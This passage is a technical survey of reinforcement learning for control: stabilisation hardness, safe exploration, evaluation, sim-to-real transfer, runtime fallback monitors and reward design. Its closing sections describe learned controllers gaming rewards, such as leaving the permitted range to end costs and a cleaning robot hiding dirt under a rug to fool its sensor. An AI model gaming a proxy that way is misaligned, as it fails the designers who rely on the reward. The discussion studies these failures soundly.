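In their example, the disturbance acts only on the first variable in the chain. They left open whether plants can be this hard to learn to stabilise when disturbances act on every variable, which makes the plant easier to identify. In *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that they can. Their plants have one unstable mode with multiplier $r$ and links of strength $v$. Two such plants can be almost identical even though no single linear gain stabilises both.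 With $r = 3$, $v = 0.5$ and ten state variables, this can happen when the plants differ by 0.002 in one entry of $B$. Measuring that entry precisely enough to tell the plants apart takes about a million steps if the input and disturbance have equal variance. Each additional variable again quadruples the number of steps.

Zeng and colleagues gave a standard model-based design every coefficient except that one entry in simulation. The run length it needed to produce a stabilising controller in 90 per cent of 200 trials still grew exponentially with the number of variables. An engineer with a nearly perfect model would fail on such a plant too, so the difficulty lies more in the plant's sensitivity than in the learning. Both hardness results concern the worst plant in a class and don't show that a typical machine is hard to learn.

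### Exploring only with controllers that share a Lyapunov function

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, restrict the learner to choosing, at each moment, among several simple controllers. An engineer first designs these controllers, using knowledge of a Lyapunov function, so that every way of switching among them is safe. This guarantee holds during and after learning, even if the learner's choices are random or badly mistaken, and it applies to virtually any learning algorithm.

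Switching between controllers can be unstable even if each one is stable by itself. For example, in a plant with two state variables, one controller might turn the state $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(2x_2, 0)$ and another might turn it into $(0, 2x_1)$. Either one alone brings every state to zero in two steps. But alternating between them takes $(1,0)$ to $(0,2)$, then to $(4,0)$, and keeps doubling the state at every step after that. A single function that decreases under both controllers would rule this out.

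The engineer can design a safe set without an exact model. Suppose the engineer knows only that the small plant has the form $x' = ax + u$, with $a$ between 1.8 and 2.2. The gains 1.4, 2 and 2.6 each shrink $|x|$ by at least 20 per cent per step for every such plant, in whatever order the learner applies them. Switching among three different gains also makes the columns $x^2$, $2xu$ and $u^2$ independent, so the learner needs no added noise for excitation. Physical knowledge can serve the same purpose. For example, a torque that opposes a pendulum's swing removes energy from it, whatever the pendulum's mass and length.

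This method replaces the missing model with knowledge of how each available controller changes the Lyapunov function. If that knowledge is wrong, for instance because $a$ is really 2.5, the gain 1.4 makes the state grow and the guarantee no longer holds. The learner also can't find a controller better than the best way of switching among those it was given.

### Enlarging a certified region

Berkenkamp and colleagues let the learner change the policy itself and expand the set of states it may visit. They model the plant with a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction $\mu(x,u)$ of the next state and a standard deviation $\sigma(x,u)$. The standard deviation is small near measured points and grows away from them. The method assumes there is a factor $\beta$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true next state lies within $\beta\sigma(x,u)$ of the prediction for all states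 and actions throughout learning.

The learner accepts a state if the Lyapunov function $v$ decreases even in the worst case that this band allows:

$$v(\mu) + L_v\beta\sigma < v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\tau .$$

$L_v$ is the Lipschitz constant of $v$. The last term covers the states between the points of a grid, where $\tau$ is the largest distance to a grid point and $L_{\Delta v}$ limits how fast the change in $v$ can vary. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

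1. Find the policy for which the largest set of the form $v(x) \le c$ passes the test.
2. Within that set, choose the state and action with the most uncertain outcome from which the plant can still recover.
3. Steer the plant there and measure the next state.
4. Update the Gaussian process and test again.

On the small plant with the gain 1.5 and $v = |x|$, $L_{\Delta v}$ is 6, and a grid with $\tau = 0.01$ requires a margin of 0.06. Suppose the uncertainty $\beta\sigma$ at $x = 1.5$ is 0.7. The worst-case next value is $0.75 + 0.7 = 1.45$, which is above the limit of $1.5 - 0.06 = 1.44$, so the learner must avoid this state. If measurements at nearby permitted states reduce the uncertainty to 0.2, the worst case falls to 0.95 and the state passes the test. States close to zero can't pass the test, because the decrease there is smaller than the margin, so the guarantee relies on the learner's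 initial controller.

Berkenkamp and colleagues trained a neural network policy in this way for a simulated inverted pendulum, and the pendulum never fell during learning. Instead of a full model, the method needs a rough model from physics, Lipschitz constants, a Gaussian process with trustworthy error bands, a Lyapunov function and a policy that is already safe in some small region. The error bands are the hardest of these to justify. For example, if the cart's track has a narrow notch between two measured positions, a Gaussian process that assumes smooth motion will give tight error bands at the notch. The grid also limits the method to plants with few state variables.

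### Starting from a safe controller

The simplest approach is to add probing noise to a controller that already stabilises the plant, keeping the noise small enough for the controller to counteract. With a gain of 1.5 and noise of at most 0.1, the small plant follows $x' = 0.5x + e$, and a state that starts within 0.2 of zero stays within 0.2. If the motor can't deliver an action larger than 1, noise of up to 0.5 could bring the state arbitrarily close to 1, the edge of the region of attraction, and stronger noise could push it past that edge. The safe noise limit therefore depends on the region of attraction and on how strongly the plant responds to an action.

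One such experiment can be enough, because Q-learning for a linear plant can reuse the same transitions in every round of improvement. The engineer can keep the safe controller running during the computation and install only the final gain. The theory of policy iteration guarantees that this gain stabilises the plant if the data contain no noise. Otherwise, someone has to test the gain or arrange for the old controller to take over if the state strays too far.

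Here the stabilising controller stands in for the model, together with a conservative estimate of its region of attraction. In a factory, the controller is often available, because a conventional one has run the process for years. It also spares the learner the exponentially hard search for a first stabilising gain. It doesn't make all further learning cheap, however. Tsiamis and colleagues prove that for some plants the regret of any learner grows at least as fast as

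$$\frac{2^{(\kappa-1)/2}}{4\sqrt n}\,\sqrt T ,$$

because some plants are indistinguishable under the optimal controller, and the probing that would separate them disturbs a chain of variables that amplifies every input.

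## How is performance measured, and does it carry over to the real plant?

After training, someone has to decide whether the new controller should replace the one already running the plant. Reinforcement learning researchers usually base such decisions on average return. They train the same algorithm several times with different random seeds, which determine the network's initial weights and the exploration noise. They then run each trained controller from many starting states and report the mean return with a confidence interval.

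The width of this interval depends mainly on the number of seeds. Five seeds with 100 starting states each give 500 runs but only five independent trainings. If the average returns of the five controllers have a standard deviation of $s$, the 95 per cent interval extends $1.24s$ either side of the mean. Narrowing it to $0.5s$ either side takes 18 seeds, however many starting states the tester adds. The interval estimates the algorithm's average return over further trainings, but an operator installs one controller and needs to know how that controller performs on average and in its worst runs.

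### Equal returns, different responses

Control engineers measure the response itself, including its settling time, overshoot and steady-state error (the distance from the target that remains once the motion has died down). They also measure the control effort (the size of the actions) and how much delay or change in actuator strength the loop can take before it becomes unstable.

Two controllers can have the same return but differ on nearly all of these measures. On the plant $x' = 2x + u$ with undiscounted cost $x^2 + u^2$, the gains 1.125 and 2.5 give the same total cost from every starting state.

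| Measure, starting from $x = 1$ | Gain 1.125 | Gain 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 9.667 | 9.667 |
| Steps to settle within 2 per cent | 30 | 6 |
| Overshoot | none | 50 per cent |
| Steady-state error under a constant push of 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.067 |
| Largest action | 1.125 | 2.5 |
| Sum of squared actions | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| Actuator strength that keeps the loop stable, relative to nominal | 89 to 267 per cent | 40 to 120 per cent |

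The first controller is slow and gentle, while the second is fast and overshoots the target. Both have more than twice the optimal cost of 4.236. Controllers with costs closer to the optimum can also behave differently. Gains of 1.5 and 1.75 both give a cost of 4.333, but the first settles in six steps and the second in three.

Neither controller in the table stabilizes the plant when there is a delay of one step. If the action depends on the previous state, the loop becomes $x_{t+1} = 2x_t - Kx_{t-1}$, which is unstable for every gain $K$. A controller that also uses its last action can stabilize the plant despite the delay, but the designer has to include that action in the state. Measuring the return without delay does not reveal this instability.

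### How much return can an inaccurate critic lose?

A classical theorem limits the return that a controller loses through errors in its value function. Suppose that $V$ differs from the optimal cost function by at most $\varepsilon$ at every state, and that the controller always picks the action with the lowest $c + \gamma V(s')$. Let $D$ be the largest excess of its true cost over the optimum. At any one step, $V$ may make the chosen action look better than it is by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, and the optimal action look worse by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. From the next state onwards the excess is at most $D$, discounted by $\gamma$. Hence

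$$D \le 2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} .$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the limit is $198\varepsilon$.

In a pole-balancing task that pays a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up, the highest possible discounted return is 100, so no controller can lose more than that. If the value function is accurate to within 1 everywhere, the theorem's bound on the loss is 198, which is too large to exclude any controller. Guaranteeing 90 per cent of the optimal return would require a value function accurate to within 0.05 at every state.

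The theorem's bound is loose because it assumes the worst error at every step, in the most harmful direction. Real errors often affect all the actions alike and leave their ranking unchanged. For $x' = 2x + u$ without a discount ($\gamma = 1$), the bound is infinite, but a cost function that is 10 per cent too low everywhere gives a gain of 1.584 instead of 1.618 and raises the true cost by less than 0.2 per cent.

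A tester also cannot measure $\varepsilon$ without knowing the optimal cost function. A related bound limits the loss to $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\delta$ is the Q-function's largest error in the optimal Bellman equation over all states and actions. If the plant has no random behaviour, a tester can calculate the error from recorded transitions, but only for states and actions that have been tried. Even a loss of zero would not imply stability, because the optimal controller can let the plant's state diverge when the discount factor is too low.

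### A fair comparison with a conventional controller

A learned controller's return means little unless it is compared with another controller's. The comparison is usually with a PID controller, which computes its action from the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. In robotics, it is often with a controller derived from equations of motion. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues argue in *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) that many published comparisons favoured the learned controller. Researchers trained it on the test task with an explicit objective, but compared it with a conventional controller whose gains had been hand-tuned for hovering. Often only the learned controller received the upcoming points of the path to be followed.

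Kunapuli and colleagues removed these differences for a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, with and without a rigid arm. They compared a neural network trained by reinforcement learning with a conventional geometric controller, an explicit formula with eight adjustable gains. An automatic search tuned the gains using the same reward and curved paths that trained the network, and both controllers received the next ten points of the path. In 1,000 test flights per vehicle, the learned controller averaged a reward of 14.2 out of 15 on the plain quadrotor, against 13.4 for the geometric one. With the arm, the learned controller averaged 13.6 and the geometric one 13.8.

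Despite these similar rewards, the two controllers responded differently. The learned controller corrected large initial errors faster but kept a small steady-state error, whereas the geometric controller's error went to zero. A longer test gives more weight to the steady state, so the average error depends on the test's length. In a separate test, the drone had to catch a thrown ball. When it had 1.53 seconds to reach the ball, the learned controller caught every ball and the geometric one caught 49 per cent. With 1.99 seconds, both caught at least 97 per cent.

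Properly tuning the conventional controller used for comparison need not take much effort. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that such a controller has few free parameters, so an automatic search may need only tens of experiments, compared with millions for general reinforcement learning.

In the underwater-vehicle simulation of *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), the best learned controller followed a pipeline with an average error of 0.142 metres, compared with 0.146 metres for a conventional controller that cancels the vehicle's nonlinear behaviour. The conventional controller needed no training, but it used the simulator's exact equations. For an unmodelled plant, a fair comparison would give the conventional controller a model fitted to the same amount of data that the learner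 received.

The controllers being compared should face the same action limits, delays and starting states, and the tester should fix all settings before the final runs. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) follows this pattern for fluid-flow control, using three starting conditions to choose a gain and eight others for the test. The selected control law reduced the objective by 16.04 per cent, 1.53 percentage points less than the reduction from a model-free competitor with the same measurements, action limits and test length. The reported spread of 0.01 points covers only the eight starting conditions, so it doesn't show how much the result would change if the training were repeated.

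Using the same reward for both controllers makes the comparison fair, but both could still score well by exploiting a flaw in that reward. Measuring the response separately from the reward gives some protection against this.

### What changes between simulator and plant

The real plant's masses and friction coefficients differ from those assumed in the simulator, and sensors, communication and computation add delay. Wear weakens the actuators, and the controller with gain 1.125 in the table fails once the motor has lost 11 per cent of its strength. The controller also feeds sensor noise into the plant, multiplied by its gain. If the sensor errors are independent at each step, the standard deviation of the state is 2.3 times that of the sensor error with gain 1.125, and 2.9 times with gain 2.5.

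In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran tested how training on a poor model affects a controller for a laboratory cart and pole. They used REINFORCE to train one neural controller on a detailed model of the rig and another on a linear model without friction. The reward was 1 for each step in which the cart stayed within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pole within 0.2 radians of upright. Both controllers reached the training target of 1,950 such steps out of 2,000. In simulation, the controller trained on the linear model also balanced the pole in the detailed model, though the cart moved slightly beyond its 0.2-metre limit.

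On the real rig, this controller failed in three of five runs. In one, the pole fell within five seconds, and in another, the cart left the track after about four seconds. In the other two runs, the pole stayed up for more than 40 seconds but the cart shook constantly. The controller trained on the detailed model balanced the pole and recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees, though more slowly from clockwise taps.

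Each controller had only five runs. If the two were equally reliable and three of the ten runs failed, all three failures would fall to the first controller by chance about one time in twelve. The constant shaking is further evidence of a real difference. Xu and Tran also calculated how strongly each physical parameter affects the loop. The friction on the cart, which the linear model leaves out, ranked fifth of twelve for the controller trained without it and ninth for the other. They therefore name this friction as a likely cause of the failures.

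Kunapuli and colleagues found a similar effect within simulation. They trained controllers on a drone whose motors responded instantly and without limit, then tested them on one with realistic motors. The learned controller earned a reward of 2.9 out of 15, compared with 13.1 when trained with realistic motors. The geometric controller scored 12.7 when trained with the idealized motors and 12.6 when trained with the realistic ones. It has eight gains to tune, so the search had less opportunity to rely on details of the simulator.

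A common remedy is domain randomisation, which draws new simulator parameters for each training run. The controller then has to work on many slightly different plants, and the designer hopes the real one resembles some of them. Kunapuli and colleagues tested the learned controller while varying the drone's mass, inertia and thrust by 20 per cent. Training with 20 per cent variation raised its reward in this test from 13.3 to 13.6, and widening the training range to 40 per cent brought no further gain.

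Randomisation covers only the differences that the designer thought to vary. If the simulator has no motor delay, varying the mass will not add one. The range can also be too wide for any single controller. A fixed gain $K$ stabilises $x' = ax + u$ only when $a$ lies between $K-1$ and $K+1$, so no fixed gain can stabilise every plant if the range of $a$ is wider than 2. Because training maximises the average over the sampled plants, a controller may score well while failing on a few of them.

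### Learned controllers on real machines

In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a learned controller had shaped the plasma in the TCV tokamak in Lausanne, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. They trained the controller in a physics simulator with an actor-critic algorithm. It then ran on the real machine without further training, setting the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. A conventional controller started each discharge and handed over once the plasma had formed. Discharges in this machine last only a few seconds, so the experiments tested fast control of an unstable plant but not long operation.

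A much longer trial took place at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant. The automation company Yokogawa used a reinforcement learning algorithm to control a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. According to European Rubber Journal's *ENEOS Materials*, the algorithm controlled the process for 35 consecutive days in January and February 2022. After it had run for almost a year, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials would officially adopt it. The companies state that it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control while meeting product quality standards. They chose a process that was controlled manually because it had been difficult to automate, so the figure does not show how much steam a well-tuned automatic controller would have saved.

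Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes the controller as still in use. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, part of coverage that Yokogawa sponsored in 2026, says that changes in temperature, feed and heat continuously disturb the butadiene purification column. Long operation under such conditions is good evidence that the controller handles ordinary disturbances, but it gives little information about rare faults that did not occur during that time.

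Particle accelerators now offer the most varied comparisons. Operators must adjust many magnets to keep a beam of particles on course, and the settings that work drift over time. Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, surveys controllers that ran on real machines, including these four:

| Accelerator | Task | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KARA, Karlsruhe | Damp oscillations of the beam | On the machine, from scratch | Higher damping rate than the commercial feedback system in every trained configuration |
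| ARES, Hamburg | Adjust the beam's position and size | In a randomised simulator | Better than Bayesian optimisation in most of 22 live trials |
| AWAKE electron line, CERN | Correct the beam's path | On the machine, about half an hour | As good as a controller trained in simulation, which came within 2 mm in one or two corrections |
| NSLS-II, New York | Keep the beam on its orbit | On a learned model, refitted once to the machine | Error of about 1 micrometre, against 5 for the standard method |

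The AWAKE learner used a Q-function that is quadratic in the action, so the best action can be calculated with a formula. On KARA, a small network on a special chip completes each calculation in 2.8 microseconds, fast enough to act on the beam continuously. Stability is easier for the ARES and AWAKE controllers because they make a series of corrections and then stop adjusting the magnets. Their results therefore don't test whether the loop would stay stable for hours.

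In simulation, the ARES controller's final error was about a tenth of Bayesian optimisation's, but the gap narrowed on the real machine. Two experienced operators achieved a slightly smaller error than the learned controller but took about ten times as long. Drift is a more serious problem. In a later project on the AWAKE line, some controllers tested weeks or months after training needed more steps or no longer converged, because the beam's response to the magnets had changed. A controller that performs well when installed therefore has to be retested at intervals.

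A learned controller may also handle a fault better than a conventional one. In a simulation of a feedback loop at the Large Hadron Collider, with one of 16 magnets stuck at a random setting, the conventional controller failed every test and a learned one succeeded in a third.

None of the accelerator deployments in Anzalone's survey has a formal safety guarantee. The operators relied on penalties in the reward, limits on the actions, and a reset whenever the controller exceeded the permitted range. These measures protect the machine from some errors but do not prove that the loop is stable.

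### Fallback at run time

Another way to protect the plant is to have a monitor switch from the learned controller to a trusted backup before the plant reaches a state from which it can't recover. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the learned controller acts only while the monitor classifies the state as recoverable. Otherwise, the backup steers the plant into a set of states and provably keeps it there. The safety proof covers the backup and the uncertainty of the fitted Gaussian process model, and it holds for any neural network used as the learned controller.

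The monitor still requires a bound on how far the state can move in one step. On the small plant with a motor limited to actions of size 1, a backup with gain 1.5 recovers only from states between $-1$ and 1. At $x = 0.5$, one action of size 0.3 in the wrong direction moves the state to 1.3, where the backup can't recover. One safe rule is to use the learned controller only while $|x| \le 0.3$ and limit its actions to size 0.3, which keeps the next state within 0.9 of zero. Finding this rule required bounds on how much the current state and the action each affect the next state.

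Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, avoid the need for such bounds by assuming a stronger backup, one that reaches the goal from every state. Their method, CALF-Wrapper, develops the earlier scheme that used a critic as a Lyapunov function, but it leaves the trained policy and critic fixed. The critic's value $\hat v$ estimates the return, so higher is better. Outside the goal region, the learned policy acts if

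$$\hat v(s_t) \ge v^\dagger + \nu ,$$

where $v^\dagger$ is the last accepted value and $\nu$ a fixed positive step. If the test fails, the learned policy may still act with a small probability that decays over time. Otherwise the backup acts.

As in the earlier scheme, the critic can pass its test only a limited number of times if its value has an upper limit, which the designer can impose by clipping. The random exceptions also stop eventually. If their probability starts at 0.5 and falls by 1 per cent per step, at most 50 are expected. Once the passed tests and the exceptions have both stopped, the backup stays in control and brings the plant to its goal.

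The theorem allows a backup that succeeds only with probability $1-\varepsilon$. This is less lenient than it sounds, because a backup that always has, for example, a 90 per cent chance of success from whatever state the plant has reached must eventually succeed with certainty. Malaniya and colleagues tested the method on four simulated plants and report an observed goal-reaching rate of 100 per cent. They state that the method does not enforce constraints.

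Lyapunov shielding corrects the learned action instead of replacing the controller. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, apply it to robot arms. Soft actor-critic adds a limited torque to that of a conventional adaptive controller, and a neural network supplies the Lyapunov function $L$. For a robot arm, the rate of change of $L$ has the form $a + b^\top\tau$, where $\tau$ is the vector of joint torques. The shield requires

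$$a + b^\top\tau \le -\alpha L$$

and, if the proposed torque violates this, applies the nearest torque that does not. The correction has a simple formula, so it takes little computation. But $a$ and $b$ come from the arm's equations and a fitted correction, so the method does not suit a plant without any model. Where $b = 0$, no torque affects $L$, and the arm's own motion must make $L$ decrease fast enough. The proof also assumes unlimited torque.

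On a simulated arm with two joints, the results depended strongly on the payload. With 0.4 kilograms, the shielded controller's average tracking error was 0.194 radians, compared with 0.416 for the conventional controller. With no payload, the shielded controller's error was 22 radians, or more than three full turns, compared with 0.5 for the conventional controller. Both payloads were within the range used in training, 0 to 1.5 kilograms. Cirrincione and Fagiolini trace the failure to states where $b$ is close to zero. The correction divides by $\|b\|^2$, so in those states a small violation produces a very large torque.

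The stability theorem can't apply to this tracking task. The task's state vector contains both the joint angles and their distances from the reference, and the theorem implies that all of them go to zero. The reference would then have to go to zero too, but in the experiment it keeps swinging by up to half a radian. The shield's condition must therefore fail at some point in a long enough run. The theorem for an imperfect model also requires a safety margin. The good results came from runs without this margin, and in a separate test the margin made tracking slightly worse than under the conventional controller alone.

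Any test of a controller with a fallback should report how often the fallback acts. *Learning When to Act* (2026) studies learners that also choose the time between actions. In one of its experiments, on a pendulum, the fallback (a shield) intervened on 80.6 per cent of steps, so the return mostly measured the shield's performance. Without the shield, a reward based on a Lyapunov function did not keep the learned controller within the same region.

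### What certifying bodies accept

Aviation regulators have started to write rules for machine learning, but not yet for controllers of this kind. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has published a concept paper with guidance for machine learning systems that assist a person (Level 1) or work in a team with people (Level 2). Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, dates the concept paper's second issue to March 2024 and places a third in a phase that runs until 2027. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* refers to the first issue.

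EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of data. The agency intends to extend it to reinforcement learning later, Unmanned Airspace reports. For now, the proposal does not specify what evidence an applicant must supply for a flight controller learned by reinforcement learning, or whether a high return or a formal proof about a fitted model would count.

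In process plants, the international standard IEC 61511 treats the safety system, which shuts the process down when a measurement crosses a limit, as separate from the system that controls normal operation. A learned controller can therefore run in the control system while engineers certify the shutdown system by established methods. Their safety case must assume that the learned controller may fail at any time and in any way, including by choosing the most harmful action it can output.

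## How does the choice of reward change the controller, and how is it gamed?

To make a learned controller respond faster or more gently, the designer changes the reward and trains it again, instead of adjusting gains as a control engineer would. The reward affects the controller only through training, according to *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023). The paper changes the reward to make a plasma controller more accurate, and shows that a trained controller can adapt to a new objective if training continues with an updated reward.

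Often the designer only changes the weights in the cost. On the plant $x' = 2x + u$, let the cost be $x^2 + \rho u^2$, where $\rho$ weights control effort. With $\rho = 1$, the optimal gain is 1.618, and the state falls below 2 per cent of its starting value in five steps. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.1 raises the gain to 1.864 and cuts the settling time to two steps. Raising $\rho$ to 10 lowers the gain to 1.516, and settling takes six steps. More extreme weights change little, because the optimal gain always lies between 1.5 and 2. No value of $\rho$ makes this loop overshoot. A designer who wants a response outside this range has to change the form of the cost.

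### Steady-state error and rapid switching

A charge for effort can make a lasting error optimal. Suppose a constant push $d$ acts on the plant, so that $x' = 2x + u + d$. Holding the state at $x$ takes the action $u = -x - d$, and each step then costs

$$x^2 + (x+d)^2 .$$

This is smallest at $x = -d/2$. The optimal controller therefore holds the system a distance of $d/2$ from the target, where it needs only half the effort. If the designer penalizes $|x|$ instead of $x^2$, the optimal resting point is exactly zero for any push smaller than 0.5. Research cited in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024) likewise found that quadratic rewards could leave notable steady-state errors in learned controllers, and that absolute-value rewards reduced them. A quadratic penalty is also very flat near the target. An error of 0.01 adds a penalty of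 0.0001 per step, which is easily smaller than the critic's error.

A policy that acts only on the present state can't cancel a push $d$ of unknown size, whatever the reward. With $u = -1.5x$, the small plant comes to rest at $x = 2d$. A PID controller solves this with its integral term, the accumulated past error. If $z$ is that running sum, the plant under the policy $u = -1.5x - 0.1z$ can settle only where $z$ stops changing, which is only at $x = 0$. The tokamak researchers give their learner integral observations for this reason. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) adds an integrating loop to the controller's action, in a form that works with any actor-critic method. The 2024 paper puts an integral term in the reward and reports a smaller steady-state error without large spikes in the state.

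Rapid switching is a different fault, which a reward that depends only on the state does not penalize. In the slower plant $x' = 1.01x + 0.01u$, with 100 steps a second and a motor that can only push fully left or fully right ($u = \pm 1$), a controller that reverses the motor at every step keeps the state within about 0.005 of zero. It gets an excellent score from such a reward but would soon wear out a real motor. Xu and Tran's laboratory cart, which shook constantly while its pole stayed up, had a reward of this kind, which was the same whether the cart shook or stood still.

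Penalizing abrupt changes with $\lambda(u_t - u_{t-1})^2$ helps here, but penalizing $u^2$ doesn't, since $u^2 = 1$ in either direction. With $\lambda = 0.001$ and a penalty of $x^2$ on the error, the regular pattern with the lowest combined penalty holds each force for about six steps, and the state then swings by 0.03 instead of 0.005. The learner's state must include the previous action because the penalty depends on it.

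### Survival bonuses and early termination

Training programs often end a run when the controller has clearly failed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 26 cases of surprising behaviour in machine learning, explains why this helps with walking robots. If a robot takes ten seconds of good steps and then thrashes on the floor, the penalties from the thrashing lower the estimated value of the good steps. Ending the run at the fall prevents those penalties.

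Ending a run ends its costs, so failing can lower the total cost. Suppose a run on $x' = 2x+u$ stops when $|x|$ reaches 10 and the cost per step is $x^2+u^2$. From $x = 3$, bringing the state to zero costs $4.236 \times 9 = 38$. Applying $u = 4$ moves the state to 10 in one step and costs only $9 + 16 = 25$, so the optimal policy from $x = 3$ is to leave the permitted range.

A charge for failing corrects this if it is large enough. The temptation is greatest just inside the limit, where giving up costs 100 and recovering costs 424, so a charge of 324 suffices. A survival bonus $b$ for each step works in the same way. Over a run that ends at step $T$ it adds

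$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t b = \frac{b}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^T\,\frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first part is the same for every policy, so the bonus is equivalent to a failure penalty of $b/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 1 is equivalent to a penalty of 100, which is too small for this plant. The bonus would have to be about 3.3.

A bonus for success can backfire when success also ends the run. If reaching a target gives a reward of 10 and each step before it gives 1, a learner with $\gamma = 0.99$ can collect a discounted reward of nearly 100 by hovering just short of the target.

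Termination rules also hide behaviour that the reward permits. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Batra's team removed the rule that ends a run when the torso drops too low, then searched for as many different gaits as possible for a simulated humanoid. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to propel itself with its hips, and its feet almost never touched the ground.

### Rewards built from specifications

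*A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) proposes a way to turn a required settling time, overshoot and steady-state error into a reward. For an error $x$, the reward has the form

$$R = \alpha e^{-\delta_\alpha x^2} + \beta e^{-\delta_\beta x^2},$$

with one wide bell curve and one narrow one. The coefficient $\alpha$ influences the early response and $\beta$ the accuracy at the end. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, $\delta_\alpha = 1$ and $\delta_\beta = 100$, for example, reducing the error from 1 to 0.5 raises the wide term by 0.41 and leaves the narrow one near zero. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0 adds only 0.01 to the wide term but 0.63 to the narrow one.

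The quadrotor reward also contains a survival bonus and a penalty on changes between consecutive actions. The designer tunes both along with the angular velocity limits that end a run. Too strong a penalty leads to large steady-state errors, presumably because it discourages the final corrections. The procedure is a heuristic, so a controller trained this way may still miss the specified settling time, and someone has to measure the actual value.

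Designers commonly penalise velocity as well as position to prevent oscillation. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) proves that the velocity penalty may be unnecessary. A pole that swings fast through the upright position will soon be far from it, so minimising future position errors already favours slowing the pole down. But the learner must still be able to measure velocity. Performance dropped significantly when the researchers removed velocities from the observations.

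### Shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged

A learner that is rewarded only at the target may explore for a very long time before it receives any reward. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell traced some well-known failures of this practice to the form of the added rewards (*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, 1999).

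Their safe form starts with a potential $\Phi(s)$, any function that gives each state a number, such as minus the distance to the target. Each step from $s$ to $s'$ earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential is bounded, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ vanishes as the run continues, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The starting state determines this number, and the policy has no influence on it. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best.

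For example, suppose a cart is two steps from its target, with a reward of 10 for arriving and $\gamma = 0.99$. One designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step closer and no penalty for steps away. Another uses the potential $\Phi = -(\text{steps to the target})$. The table gives the total discounted reward.

| Behaviour | Arrival reward only | Bonus for each step closer | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
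| Goes straight to the target | 9.9 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Steps forward and back forever | 0 | 50.3 | 2 |

With the plain bonus, going back and forth earns four times as much as arriving. With the potential, each step back cancels what the step forward earned, and the endless loop gains exactly 2, the starting distance. Going straight gains the same 2, plus the 9.9 for arriving.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that this form is necessary. Any other reward added to transitions, except one that only rescales the original reward, may make a worse policy optimal on some plant. If more is known about the plant, other changes can be harmless too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

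If a run ends early, the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ changes how the learner ranks one ending against another, so designers set the potential of the final state to zero. The term can also grow when the control loop diverges, in which case the proof no longer applies. For example, with $\Phi = -x^2$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a state that grows by a factor of 1.4 per step, the term nearly doubles in magnitude at every step.

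The theorem also doesn't cover policies whose training stopped early. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose Q-values are initialized from the potential. Shaping therefore acts like an initial guess. Enough experience corrects a bad guess, but until then the policy tends to move towards states with higher potential. If the potential is the negative of the straight-line distance to a target behind a wall, a half-trained robot will drive towards the wall. Even a fully trained policy is only optimal for the original reward, and it may be unstable if future rewards are heavily discounted.

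Shaping also does not correct a flaw in the original reward. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated cleaning robot on a floor of 25 cells, four of them dirty. A sensor counted the cells that looked clean. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or lay a rug over it, and the sensor registered both as clean. After 500 training runs with potential-based shaping, the robot scored 23 out of 24 on the sensor. It had covered dirt twice and delivered none to the bin.

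### What counts as gaming the reward

The sensor count in Osei's experiment is a proxy reward, a number that training maximises in place of the outcome the designer wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of gaming a proxy in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises its expected return but lowers the expected true return, and unhackable if no change does.

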